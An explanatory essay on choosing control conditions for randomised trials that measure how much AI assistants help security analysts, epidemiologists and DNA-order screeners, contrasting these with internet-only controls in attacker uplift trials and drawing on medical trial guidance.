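# Choosing the control condition in trials of AI assistance for security and biosecurity defenders

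## What uplift trials measure, and why attacker trials use an internet-only control

An uplift trial measures how much access to an artificial intelligence (AI) system changes people's performance at a task. Researchers recruit participants, give some of them the AI system, set everyone the same work and compare the scores. The change, called uplift, is always relative to a stated alternative, such as a web browser, a set of professional tools or an older AI model. AI companies and governments use these trials to judge whether chatbots could help untrained people attack computer networks or make biological weapons. The same method can measure how much AI helps defenders: the analysts who investigate break-ins, the epidemiologists who track outbreaks, and the staff of DNA-synthesis companies who check orders for dangerous sequences. In attacker trials, the comparison group usually has only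 the internet. Defenders start out much better equipped, so researchers have to decide again what the comparison group should have.

### From two groups to one effect

Suppose a security analyst with an AI assistant traces an alert to its cause in twenty minutes. The analyst might have needed twenty minutes without the assistant, or ten, so the time alone doesn't show whether the assistant helped. The assistant's effect is the difference between Y(1), the analyst's result on a task with the assistant, and Y(0), the same analyst's result on the same task without it. Nobody can observe both, because an analyst who has solved a case once already knows its cause.

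A trial gets round this by averaging over groups. The researchers let chance decide who joins the treatment arm, which receives the AI system, and who joins the control arm, which works without that system. With enough participants, skill and motivation end up spread about evenly between the arms, and the control arm's average stands in for what the treatment arm would have scored without the AI. The estimated uplift is then:

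mean score in the treatment arm − mean score in the control arm

Random assignment matters because people who take up AI early tend to be more skilled or more motivated than those who do not. In a plain comparison of users with non-users, these differences would look like an effect of the software. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists this problem among the threats to uplift studies.

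The subtraction measures the effect of access to the assistant, so a participant in the treatment arm who hardly opens it still counts as treated. It also counts the effect of any other difference between the arms as an effect of the AI. If the treatment arm receives an assistant and a structured workflow while the control arm receives neither, nobody can tell which of the two helped. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* calls this a non-equivalent control condition, and proposes a reporting template with a blank for what the AI was "compared with".

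Uplift can be zero or negative. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) call "human uplift study" a misnomer because some of these studies find no improvement.

### Three trials of novices

In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site ran the largest laboratory trial so far, in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together model a virology workflow. The trial randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the leading large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

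The main outcome was completion of three core tasks, which four of the 77 people with LLMs achieved (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with the internet only (6.6%). The uplift was about −1.4 percentage points, and the ratio of the two rates was 0.79. With so few successes, the ratio is very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which is consistent with either a large loss or a large gain. Other measures tended to favour the LLM group. In cell culture, one of the core tasks, 68.8% succeeded with LLMs and 55.3% without (P = 0.059). People with LLMs also tended to get further through the intermediate steps of the work. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated a gain of about 1.4-fold, but its interval also included no effect.

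The result is also specific to the models of mid-2025. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), written for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, reviews the participants' transcripts. It finds that these models often gave wrong advice, including consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make.

Meanwhile, RAND had run a trial of offensive hacking for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 157 participants attempted a series of security challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Half had AI tools, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and half had no AI. The challenges formed three attack chains, each running from initial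 access to a final goal. Uplift in completing a whole chain was generally not statistically significant, and almost everyone in both groups failed the harder chains, so any effect of AI on those chains would have been hard to detect. On the easiest chain, novices gained 18 percentage points and more technical participants gained 5. Most of the novices' gain came on the first questions, where AI seemed to help people get started.

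That trial's results became outdated even faster. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program in which an AI model works through a task largely by itself. Using models available in April 2026, it solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than 20 dollars in total, with prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge.

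*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by the data company Scale AI and SecureBio, found a large gain on computer-based biology problems. The study gave 57 novices questions from eight test sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. It randomly assigned 47 participants with a science or engineering background to one condition, but the other 10 alternated between working with LLMs and working with the internet only, so only part of the study was strictly a randomised trial. The paper's headline result is that LLM users were 4.16 times more accurate. That figure is an odds ratio, which compares the two groups' odds of answering correctly and is higher than the ratio of their accuracy rates. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times the internet-only rate.

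On one of the eight test sets, a long virology design problem, control participants scored 0.582 and LLM users 0.534, a difference too small to be meaningful. The researchers had given participants the key published paper for this task. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this is why the LLM users had no advantage, since participants only had to read the paper instead of searching for literature. The evidence is weaker because part of the instructions to participants was accidentally missing. But if their explanation is right, giving the control arm a single document was enough to remove an effect that was large on most of the other tests.

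### Control condition and baseline

The control condition is all the tools, information, time and training available to the comparison group in a study. Researchers often also call this the baseline, which causes confusion. Paskov and colleagues, who interviewed 16 researchers with experience of uplift studies, distinguish the two terms. They use a control condition to identify the effect of AI within a study, and a baseline as a reference point for judging the size of an effect or comparing it across studies and over time.

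The Scale and SecureBio study has both a control group and an expert baseline. On one test of practical virology knowledge, novices with only the internet scored 0.051 and novices with LLMs scored 0.277, an uplift of 0.226. Experts without LLMs averaged 0.222, so the novices with LLMs reached a level that usually takes years of training. But the gap of 0.055 between those novices and the experts does not measure the effect of AI, because the experts were different people and had 15 to 30 minutes per question.

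Baselines also change as ordinary software improves. A researcher who always compares the newest model with current tools may record a series of small gains while people's absolute ability rises a lot. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed compared this to the frog in slowly heating water. Keeping the old baseline avoids this problem, but after a few years it no longer reflects how anyone works.

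### Why the internet suits a novice attacker

Attacker trials inform a decision, usually whether a company may release a model and with what safeguards. The people of most concern are novices without the support of a laboratory or security team, and they will have the web whatever the company decides. The relevant comparison is therefore between a novice with the model and the same novice with a search engine. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), by Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, defines uplift as the increase in a non-expert's ability "relative to public tools alone", and its control participants had a traditional search engine. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study with employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, also used an internet-only control.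 One of the Active Site trial's co-authors, writing for the evaluation organisation METR (2026), similarly described its question as whether novices could use AI to do laboratory work that they "could not otherwise perform".

A control group without web access would exaggerate the danger. Much hazardous knowledge is already public, and a chatbot that repeats a textbook adds little for someone who can find the textbook. Gupta and colleagues point out that an early classroom exercise, in which chatbots surfaced sensitive information for non-scientists, had no control arm. The exercise therefore could not show how much of that information a web search would have turned up. The web is also a strong alternative to a chatbot. Participants in both arms of the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single LLM.

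Hong and colleagues gave their internet-only control arm search engines, public databases, online textbooks, preprints and video, and let participants read discussion forums but not post. They blocked LLM websites and the AI summaries above search results. They also blocked email and messaging, which participants could have used to find a human tutor. The arm therefore represents an untrained person working alone, without AI but otherwise free to read online.

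An internet-only control suits other attackers less well. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of threats and safeguards, argues for reporting uplift separately by type of user. States and well-funded groups may gain less in relative terms because they are already capable, although a small gain for them could matter more. Attackers can also now go beyond the web and use open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves, such as the one introduced in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Paskov and colleagues note that as openly available models improve, the comparison that matters for a decision changes.

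### What defenders already have

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's systems and investigates security alerts. Its analysts depend on security information and event management (SIEM) software, which gathers activity records from servers, firewalls and user accounts and checks them against rules. It raises an alert when, for example, one account logs in from two distant countries within an hour. Endpoint tools on each laptop and server record which programs start and what they connect to, and let an analyst cut an infected machine off from the network. Threat-intelligence services supply lists of internet addresses and file fingerprints that investigators have linked to known attackers. Email filters hold back suspicious messages before staff open them.

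An analyst who finds a strange file might look up its fingerprint in threat intelligence, search endpoint records for other machines that ran it, and then read email and network logs to learn how it arrived. A web search can help with the first step but hardly at all with the others, because the evidence they rely on is inside the organisation.

Biosecurity defenders also have specialized tools. Epidemiologists use statistical software and surveillance data, such as case reports from clinics, laboratory results and measurements of viral material in wastewater. They can estimate how fast an outbreak is growing or notice a count well above the seasonal norm. Staff who screen DNA orders use software that compares each requested sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins and flags close matches. They also check customers against sanctions lists and judge whether a flagged order has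 a legitimate purpose.

Some of this software already contains machine learning, and the same workplaces are starting to use AI assistants. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that any control group will have some technology, perhaps including something that "used to be called AI but now it's no longer AI".

An internet-only control would strip defenders of most of this equipment, so the trial would measure uplift under conditions they don't work in. Suppose analysts resolve 30% of test cases with only a web browser and 50% with a browser and an AI assistant. With their ordinary tools they resolve 70%, and adding the assistant raises this to 74%. A trial with an internet-only control would report a gain of 20 percentage points, but a SOC that bought the assistant would gain only 4. An internet-only control can also understate the gain. An assistant that searches an organisation's own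 logs, for example, might add almost nothing to a browser but a great deal to a full set of tools.

The choice of control also affects comparisons of attack and defence. The experts consulted for the US National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) judge that near-term advances in AI are likely to favour attackers. Sperisen and colleagues caution that tests of offence alone leave out whatever AI does for defenders. Defender trials would fill that gap, but their results can't be directly subtracted from those of attacker trials because the baselines differ. RAND's 18-point gain for novices was measured against people with little skill and no AI, whereas a gain for SOC analysts would be measured against trained staff with working equipment. Before recruiting, the designers of a defender trial have to decide whether the control arm should represent work with those ordinary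 tools alone or current practice, including any AI already in use.

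## Which alternative the control arm should stand for

Researchers can choose from at least five controls for a defender trial, of which ordinary tools and current practice are the most realistic. Each control lets them answer a different question, and the same assistant can perform much better than one control but only slightly better than another.

### Five controls and their questions

In a trial where analysts have to work out how a malicious file reached a company laptop, a no-tools control arm would get extracts from the logs on paper, with no search software and no web. Comparing that arm with fully equipped analysts would show how much all their equipment together adds to unaided skill. Hardly any defender works without tools, so a no-tools control mainly helps researchers judge how hard a task is.

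Participants in an internet-only control have only a web browser. Comparing them with participants who also have an assistant shows how much the assistant helps people who, like novice attackers, otherwise have only public information.

An ordinary-tools control gives analysts the specialised software they normally use, but no AI assistant. It shows what an AI assistant adds to that software.

A current-practice control lets analysts work as they do today, including pasting suspicious scripts into a chatbot if they already do that. Comparing the new assistant with this control shows what would change if their organisation adopted it now.

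In a rival control, the control arm uses a competing product or simple automation, such as a script that sorts alerts by fixed rules. This shows whether the new assistant beats something else the organisation could install.

An example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a case takes an analyst 60 minutes unaided, 40 minutes with ordinary tools, 30 minutes with ordinary tools and a general chatbot, and 24 minutes with ordinary tools and a new assistant built for security work.

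| Control arm | Control time | Time with the new assistant | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 60 minutes | 24 minutes | 36 minutes (60%) |
| Ordinary tools | 40 minutes | 24 minutes | 16 minutes (40%) |
| Current practice, including a chatbot | 30 minutes | 24 minutes | 6 minutes (20%) |

All three percentages are correct, but a buyer who uses the wrong one will misjudge the saving. A team that uses a chatbot and handles 100 such cases a month spends 50 hours on them. With the new assistant it would spend 40 hours, saving 10. A manager who had read that the assistant "saves 60%" would expect to save 30.

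The 60% figure also includes time saved by other software, because the treatment arm has ordinary tools as well as the assistant, while the no-tools arm has neither. Ordinary tools account for 20 of the 36 minutes saved. A general chatbot would have saved another 10, so only the last 6 depend on having the new assistant instead of the chatbot. A trial of the assistant alone against no tools would exclude the time saved by ordinary tools, but the four times in the example are not enough to predict its result.

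Savings across these steps can be added in minutes but not in percentages, because each percentage is a share of a different starting time. The steps save 33%, 25% and 20%, which leaves 2/3 × 3/4 × 4/5 = 2/5 of the original hour. A reader can therefore convert a result from one control to another only if someone has measured the step between the two under similar conditions.

Mohr, Spring and colleagues (2009) warn researchers who test psychological treatments, in *The selection and design of control conditions for randomized controlled trials*, that a trial's result can depend as much on the choice of control as on the treatment. In the invented example, the choice of control accounts for the whole range from 20% to 60%.

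### Matching the attacker trials

One argument for an internet-only control is that it makes defender trials comparable with attacker trials. Governments want to know whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, so both effects need to be measured against the same baseline. Attacker trials usually give the control group a browser without AI, and by this argument defender trials should do the same.

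An internet-only control arm would represent what attackers would use without the AI assistance being tested, but not what defenders would use. Giving both sides only the internet would therefore not give them the same starting point, even though their equipment would be identical.

Using the same control for attackers and defenders can reverse the conclusion about which side benefits more. In the previous section's invented case, an assistant raised analysts' success rate by 20 percentage points over a browser but by only 4 points over their ordinary tools. Suppose attackers would otherwise use a browser, and the assistant raises their success rate by 10 points over it. If the control is a browser for both sides, defenders appear to benefit twice as much as attackers. But relative to what each side would otherwise use, attackers gain 10 points and defenders only 4.

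Clinical researchers have also had to decide how much to value comparability between trials. The International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH), through which European, Japanese and American regulators agree on standards for drug trials, published *Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* in 2000, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued the same text in 2001 as *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials*. A placebo, or inert pill, is a much more uniform control than a web browser. Even so, according to the FDA guidance, placebo trials of two drugs cannot reliably show which drug is better, because the conditions of the studies may have been quite different. Attacker and defender trials differ from each other more than two such drug trials do, in their tasks, their participants and often their units, and nobody has a way to convert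 a completed intrusion into minutes saved on an investigation.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) later convened an expert panel on controls for trials of behavioural treatments, such as talking therapies and programmes to help people stop smoking. *The Selection of Comparators for Randomized Controlled Trials of Health-Related Behavioral Interventions* (Freedland, King and colleagues, 2019) gives the panel's recommendations. The panel accepts that results are easier to pool when trials use the same control, but holds that researchers have a "higher responsibility" to answer their own trial's question, even if that requires a different control from the one earlier trials used.

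Giving attackers and defenders the same internet-only control is still right for a study of how much a model adds to public information in attack and in defence. Researchers can also apply the same rule to both sides instead of giving them the same equipment, comparing each side with what it would use without the assistant. If they also want a common reference point, they can have a separate group do the tasks with only a browser and report its score as a baseline.

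### Isolating the effect of AI

Researchers who want to know what AI itself contributes have a different reason to reject the browser as the control condition. Both arms need the specialised tools. If only the AI arm has them, their effect will be attributed to AI, and if neither arm has them, the result will describe a workplace without them. If the control arm already has a chatbot, the comparison will leave out any help that the chatbot and the new assistant both give. On this argument, the control arm should have ordinary tools and no AI assistants.

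Medicine has a close equivalent, the add-on study. Every patient receives the standard treatment plus either the new drug or a placebo, assigned at random. According to the FDA guidance, researchers commonly study drugs for cancer, epilepsy and heart failure this way. The design is especially useful when the standard treatment prevents death or irreversible harm, so withholding it would be unethical. Defenders face a milder version of this constraint. A security team could hardly switch off endpoint tools for half its analysts while real attackers were probing the network, so trials that remove ordinary tools have to use simulated cases.

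The guidance gives two cautions about add-on studies that also apply to trials of AI assistance. First, an add-on study establishes only the effect of the combination, so a trial of an assistant added to log-search software does not show what the assistant would do without that software. Second, add-on studies tend to succeed only when the new treatment works by a different mechanism from the standard one. By analogy, an assistant that summarises warnings already on the analyst's screen may add little, while one that writes difficult database queries may add much more.

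A control arm with ordinary tools "without AI" is hard to define because security software already includes machine learning. A participant in the interviews by Paskov and colleagues gave the example of Copilot, an AI assistant for programmers. Programmers already had editors that completed their lines, so studies of Copilot measured a gain over earlier automation. Removing all the machine learning from security software would leave analysts with tools that nobody uses. A workable definition excludes assistants that analysts can question in ordinary language but allows built-in detection. Researchers have to decide on the exact definition themselves and publish it.

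In a workplace that already uses chatbots, an ordinary-tools control also requires taking them away from the control arm. Freedland, Mohr and colleagues (2011), in *Usual and Unusual Care*, call the medical version constrained usual care. In their example, participants in a trial of a behavioural treatment for panic disorder may have to do without certain anti-anxiety drugs. The constraint keeps the comparison clean but makes the control arm less like normal practice. Analysts who have come to rely on a chatbot may also work more slowly without it than analysts who never had one, in which case the trial would overstate what AI adds.

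An ordinary-tools control therefore suits a question about AI as a whole. In the invented example, the 40% saving fairly measures what analysts gain from this assistant compared with working without AI assistants. A team that already has a chatbot would save 20% by buying the assistant.

### Informing a defender's decision

The argument for using current practice as the control is that a trial should help an organisation decide whether to adopt an assistant. The organisation needs to compare what will happen if it adopts the assistant with what will happen if it does not. Without the assistant, its staff will carry on as they do now, with whatever AI they already use, so the control arm should do the same.

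The reasoning is sound for this purpose, and medicine offers a precedent. *Early technology review* describes how advisers persuaded the developers of a medical technology to change a planned control so that it reflected current practice more closely. The original design would have produced comparisons irrelevant to health professionals and to the bodies that pay for treatment.

But a current-practice control leaves out the gains defenders have already made with AI. In the invented example, AI has cut the time per case from 40 minutes to 24, but a current-practice trial would measure only the last 6 of those 16 minutes. A security manager deciding whether to buy the new assistant needs the 6-minute figure, because the team will keep the 10 minutes saved by the chatbot either way. A government that asks how much AI has strengthened its country's defenders needs the full 16 minutes. If it relied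 on current-practice trials, it could conclude that AI had done little for defence just when defenders were adopting it fastest.

Current practice also differs between organisations. Suppose half the analysts in a trial come from a company that uses chatbots and take 30 minutes on a task without the new assistant, while the other half come from a company that bans them and take 40. The control arm averages 35 minutes. If everyone takes 24 minutes with the new assistant, the average saving is 11 minutes, or 31%. But the saving is 20% at the first company and 40% at the second, so the average is wrong for both. Freedland and colleagues found the same weakness in medical trials in their 2011 review. Usual care varies between clinics and changes during long studies, so two control groups called "usual care" may have little in common. Trials with defenders can address this by reporting results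 separately for organisations that work differently and recording which AI tools the control arm actually used.

Researchers can also misjudge how good current practice is. The review gives an example from England, where community mental health teams had long cared for people with severe mental illness. Early trials seemed to show that assertive community treatment, a more intensive and expensive approach, worked better, and the government invested heavily in it. Later research found no advantage on the most important outcomes, particularly the rate of hospital admission. One critic, Burns, argued that researchers might have discovered this years earlier if they had treated the existing teams as a serious alternative. Instead, they had labelled the teams "treatment as usual" and described them less carefully than the new approach. A security trial risks the same mistake if it describes its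 new assistant in detail but its control arm only as "existing workflow".

Current practice can also be poor. If a team has never set up its log searches properly, almost any assistant will look good beside it, and fixing the searches might provide some of the same gain more cheaply. Freedland, King and colleagues' panel separates usual care from the standard of care, meaning treatment that follows the best current guidelines. In their example, family doctors have a guideline for helping patients stop smoking but follow it inconsistently. A trial can compare a new programme with what doctors actually do, or with what they would do if they all followed the guideline. The guideline version is more uniform and probably harder to beat, but less typical of ordinary practice. A defender trial could likewise use a team's tools as they are or have an expert configure them first. Comparing those two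 control arms would show how much the team could gain without buying anything.

### Choosing by the purpose of the trial

Each of the three arguments is valid for the question it starts from. The NIH panel based its advice on this point, agreeing unanimously that the most important consideration in choosing a control is whether it fits the trial's primary purpose. According to Freedland and colleagues, many disputes about controls are actually about that purpose. A reviewer who asks for a different control may therefore be proposing a study with a different purpose without realizing it.

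Under the panel's procedure, researchers first state the purpose, then pick the control that would best serve it, and only then consider obstacles such as cost or ethics. If a small change to the control removes the obstacle, they make the change. If only a substantially different control is feasible, they should reconsider the research question, because a trial with that control would answer a different one. This order guards against starting with the control that is easiest to run, a common temptation in AI trials. An internet-only arm is cheap because it needs no software licences or realistic company network, but that does not mean it can represent a security team.

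The panel also lists properties by which to judge a control. Three matter most for defenders:

- Relevance is how closely the control corresponds to something that people use in the real world.
- Formidability is how much the control itself improves results, and so how hard it is to beat.
- Resemblance is how similar the control is to the new treatment apart from the ingredient under test.

These properties often conflict. A copy of the new assistant's screen with the AI switched off closely resembles the assistant but has almost no relevance, because nobody would buy it. It would still be a good control for testing whether a gain came from the AI or the screen layout. A team's existing chatbot is relevant and formidable, but it differs from the new assistant in many ways, so a trial against it cannot show which feature caused the result.

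The control should usually get stronger as a product matures. The panel reasons that a very strong control in an early study can lead people to abandon a promising idea, while a weak control in a late study can lead them to adopt something useless. For defenders, this suggests testing a prototype against ordinary tools to see whether it helps at all, then testing the product against current practice or the best rival before a large purchase.

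The two medical texts differ on whether a trial can measure a treatment's absolute effect. According to the FDA guidance, a placebo trial can, while a trial against another drug measures only relative effect. The NIH panel calls it an error to think that a trial can measure how well a treatment works independently of any comparison. The panel's view fits AI assistants better. A placebo pill does nothing, so it gives drug trials a natural zero. A trial of an assistant has no such zero, because an analyst without an assistant still searches, reads and asks colleagues, and how well that works depends on the tools and the workplace.

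### When a trial finds no difference

Suppose a trial compares a new assistant with the chatbot that analysts already use and finds no difference. Both may help equally, neither may help, or the trial may have been unable to detect a real difference because the tasks were too easy or analysts hardly opened the new product. In the last case, the trial lacked what the FDA guidance calls assay sensitivity, the ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. Finding a real difference shows that a trial had this ability, but a trial that finds no difference usually contains no such proof.

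A third arm lets one trial compare the new assistant with both ordinary tools and the existing chatbot. Some drug trials use this design, giving patients the new drug, an established drug or a placebo. If the established drug beats the placebo, the trial could detect a working drug, so the new drug's failure to beat the placebo is stronger evidence that it doesn't work. A defender trial could give one group ordinary tools, a second group those tools and the existing chatbot, and a third group the tools and the new assistant. With the invented times of 40, 30 and 24 minutes, the government would learn that the new assistant saves 16 minutes over ordinary tools, and the security manager would learn that it saves 6 minutes over the existing chatbot.

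Even with a third arm, a trial that can detect the chatbot's 10-minute advantage over ordinary tools may miss the assistant's 6-minute advantage over the chatbot. Smaller differences take more participants to detect, which is why, according to the guidance, comparisons with an active drug are expected to be larger than comparisons with a placebo. If times vary equally in all groups, the number of participants needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference. Detecting the 6-minute difference therefore takes about seven times as many analysts as detecting the assistant's 16-minute advantage over ordinary tools, since (16/6)² is roughly 7.

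The NIH panel is more sceptical than the drug regulators and warns that a three-arm trial "can cause more problems than it solves". It prefers answering one question well to answering several poorly. This is a strong objection for defender trials because experienced participants are scarce. Splitting 60 analysts into three groups of 20 could leave every comparison too weak to use. The third arm is worth including when a null result would otherwise be impossible to interpret and the researchers can recruit enough people to fill it.

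Researchers run a non-inferiority trial when they want to show that a product is no worse than its rival, for example because it costs less or keeps sensitive logs inside the organisation. Before the trial starts, they set a margin, which is the largest shortfall they will accept, and afterwards they check whether the confidence interval rules out a shortfall that large. The FDA guidance limits the margin to the smallest benefit the established drug reliably gives over a placebo. The invented example shows why. The general chatbot saves 10 minutes over ordinary tools. If a trial allowed a cheaper rival to be up to 15 minutes slower than the chatbot, a product that did nothing could pass, because analysts with only ordinary tools are 10 minutes slower. A margin of 5 minutes would ensure that the rival kept at least half of the chatbot's benefit.

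Researchers need earlier trials that reliably measured the established product's effect to set such a margin. Drug developers may have decades of placebo trials. Nobody has a comparable record for AI assistants in security or epidemiology, and an assistant's maker may change the underlying model within months. A claim that one assistant is "as good as" another is therefore much harder to support than a claim that it is better.

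A comparison between rivals also has to be fair. In drug trials, researchers can tilt the result by giving too low a dose of the older drug, recruiting patients who have already tried it without success, or measuring results when the new drug looks best. The same problems can arise in trials with defenders. The new product's engineers may tune it while the rival runs on default settings, or the participants may be analysts who volunteered because they disliked the rival. Measuring the time to a first answer will favour a fast assistant over a slower one that finds the whole intrusion.

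### Naming the alternative

In interviews that Paskov and colleagues conducted in July and August 2025, researchers who run AI trials described controls ranging from basic internet search to other software and even access to human experts. They found the choice unusually difficult because a language model rarely replaces one earlier tool, and people instead add it to the tools they already use. Paskov and colleagues class a badly chosen control as a threat to construct validity, which is whether a study measures what it is supposed to measure. Randomisation doesn't fix this problem, and a larger sample only makes the estimate of the wrong effect more precise.

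The practitioners proposed that researchers describe the technology or workflow the AI displaces and tie the control to the decision or threshold the result will inform. If the right reference point is unclear, researchers could consult the people who will use the result. The practitioners also proposed that the field agree, where feasible, on standard bundles of control tools for common settings, such as academic research and professional services. A standard bundle for security teams, with specified log-search, endpoint and intelligence tools, would let readers compare defender trials with one another, which is more attainable than making them comparable with the attacker trials. The bundle would need regular revision as ordinary tools change. The proposals reflect little experience of defenders buying products, because they come from a small group in which only one person worked at an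 AI company, and seven of the 16 studies the group discussed concerned misuse by attackers.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* turns the same idea into a reporting rule. Researchers should be able to state their finding in one sentence that gives the population and task, the AI access, the size of the change with its confidence interval, the outcome, the counterfactual, the study period, and the limits beyond which the claim needs more evidence. The guidelines treat a claim that does not fit this template as a sign of overreach. They also ask researchers to name the comparison in their paper's title and to justify their choice of control.

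For the invented example, the sentence might read: "Over four weeks, access to the new assistant reduced the average time security analysts spent per case investigating malicious files by 6 minutes (95% confidence interval 2 to 10), compared with ordinary tools and a general chatbot; other tasks and models need further evidence." To report 16 minutes, an author would have to write "compared with ordinary tools and no AI assistant", and a reader whose team already had a chatbot would see that the figure did not apply to them.

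The rule requires authors to name a counterfactual but doesn't ensure that they choose a good one. The guidelines have not yet gone through community review or a pilot, and some of their requirements conflict. They accept standard practice as a control but also call for identical interfaces in both arms, with the AI features disabled for the control group. Analysts who work in an unfamiliar interface with a disabled panel are no longer following standard practice. A researcher who wants to inform a purchasing decision should keep the real workflow and accept that the trial also tests the interface.

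A short label for the control arm can also hide as much as "usual care" does in medicine. *Control intervention design for preclinical and clinical trials*, a set of consensus recommendations from stroke-rehabilitation researchers, recommends describing the planned control, the control participants actually received, and the local system of care around it. For a security trial, that would mean listing the tools and their versions, the AI the control arm was allowed to use and the AI it did use, and how the team normally divides its work.

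## When defenders' ordinary work already includes AI

Most security teams and many epidemiologists now use AI at work, so a control arm without it may not match how anyone does the job. Researchers who want such an arm have to take tools away from people who are used to them. Some participants may then use AI in secret, and some people may refuse to join the trial. Either can make AI look less useful than it is.

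### How many defenders use AI

In late 2024, a team led by the Public Health Agency of Canada surveyed 105 fellows in field epidemiology training programmes in Canada, Europe and the United States. According to CIDRAP's *Adoption of artificial intelligence outpaces training in field epidemiology programs*, two-thirds used AI in their work, but only one in five had received any training in it. Of those who used AI, 30% did so daily and 42% weekly, mostly to fix errors in code (91%) or to write it (75%).

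AI use varied by programme. In the European programme, 32 of the 36 fellows used AI, compared with 30 of the 56 in the US programme and 7 of the 13 in the Canadian one. A control arm without AI would have misrepresented how almost all the European fellows worked, though it would have been fairly accurate for nearly half of the US fellows. Only about half of the invited fellows answered the survey, and those who didn't may use AI less.

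A more recent survey covers security analysts. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), written for the security training company SANS Institute, reports answers from 444 people who work in or around SOCs. Of these, 79% used AI or machine-learning tools, 36% as part of a defined workflow and 43% outside one. No more than 12% said that their SOC prohibits them. The 79% probably overstates the use of AI assistants, because the question also covered the machine learning in detection software. The use outside defined workflows complicates trial design, because analysts who pick up AI tools on their own leave no official record of current practice.

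AI use is also growing quickly. In a separate SANS survey, 78% of organisations used AI in cybersecurity in 2026, up from 50% in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *SANS Warns of AI Governance Gap as Use by Security Teams Surges*.

How much a ban on AI changes the work depends on the task. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC practitioners, and only people who had used LLMs could take part. They valued LLMs for summarising threat intelligence, drafting incident reports and making sense of unfamiliar systems. One practitioner, for example, gave a model the documentation for an unfamiliar wireless controller and then the device's log. But most rejected LLMs for core decisions such as detecting and analysing incidents. Removing AI from a trial of report writing would therefore disrupt an established habit, while removing it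 from a trial of judging alerts might change little. The effect of a ban also depends on job title, since four of the six managers used LLMs daily but none of the seven analysts did.

### A trial that dropped its arm without AI

*Generative Artificial Intelligence for Data Analysis* (Dhokotera, Joubert and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at the Swiss Tropical and Public Health Institute in Basel that shows what researchers lose when they give up the control without AI. In 2024, the researchers invited 338 postgraduate students and academic staff, but only 31 took part, fewer than half the number planned. They randomly assigned 15 to use ChatGPT's built-in analysis, in which the user uploads a dataset and the chatbot runs the calculations. The other 16 used R or Stata, two standard statistical programs, with ChatGPT as a helper. Both groups could also search the internet, and everyone had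 already had a ChatGPT subscription for a month.

Participants had 45 minutes to analyse a simulated health dataset. They had to summarise it in a table, choose a statistical model, decide which variables could distort the result, interpret the estimate and draw a graph. Two reviewers marked the work against a 17-point checklist. One person in the R or Stata group submitted nothing, which left 15 in each group.

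| Outcome | ChatGPT's built-in analysis | R or Stata plus ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 17 | 9.4 | 8.5 |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Participants who made no serious mistakes | 6.7% | 26% |

The difference in scores could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.55). The built-in group happened to include more people who rated themselves advanced programmers, 7 of 15 against 4 of 16. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups, the built-in group went from leading by 0.93 points to trailing by 0.26.

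The difference in time was statistically significant (p = 0.002). The measured difference may understate the true one, because the average time in the R or Stata group equalled the time limit. Most of that group presumably worked until the limit, and some might have continued past it if allowed.

In contrast, the last row of the table favours R or Stata. Only one person using the built-in analysis avoided serious mistakes, meaning those that led to a wrong result, compared with about four in the R or Stata group. With numbers this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large about a third of the time, and the researchers added this comparison after the trial. Still, the result fits the detailed marks, which show that the R or Stata group more often chose the right model and handled distorting variables correctly, although the built-in group did better on tables and graphs.

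In one participant's account, ChatGPT mislabelled a statistical result in a way that could cause a serious mistake. The statistical model estimates how a factor such as smoking changes the odds of a disease. Its raw output is a coefficient on a logarithmic scale, which the analyst has to convert into an odds ratio. ChatGPT gave the raw coefficient but labelled it an odds ratio. A coefficient of 0.5, for example, corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.65, meaning that smokers have 65% higher odds. Someone who trusted the label would think that smoking halves the odds.

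The original plan included a third group that would use R or Stata without ChatGPT or the internet. When too few people signed up, Dhokotera and colleagues dropped it as the group "least representative of standard data analysis practices". That was reasonable for an institute choosing between two ways of using ChatGPT, but without the third group, the trial cannot show whether ChatGPT helped at all. Scores of 9.4 and 8.5 could mean that it helped or hurt, depending on whether people without AI would have scored 4 or 12. One participant wrote that finishing in time would have been impossible without ChatGPT, but this was a guess, since the participant never tried working without it.

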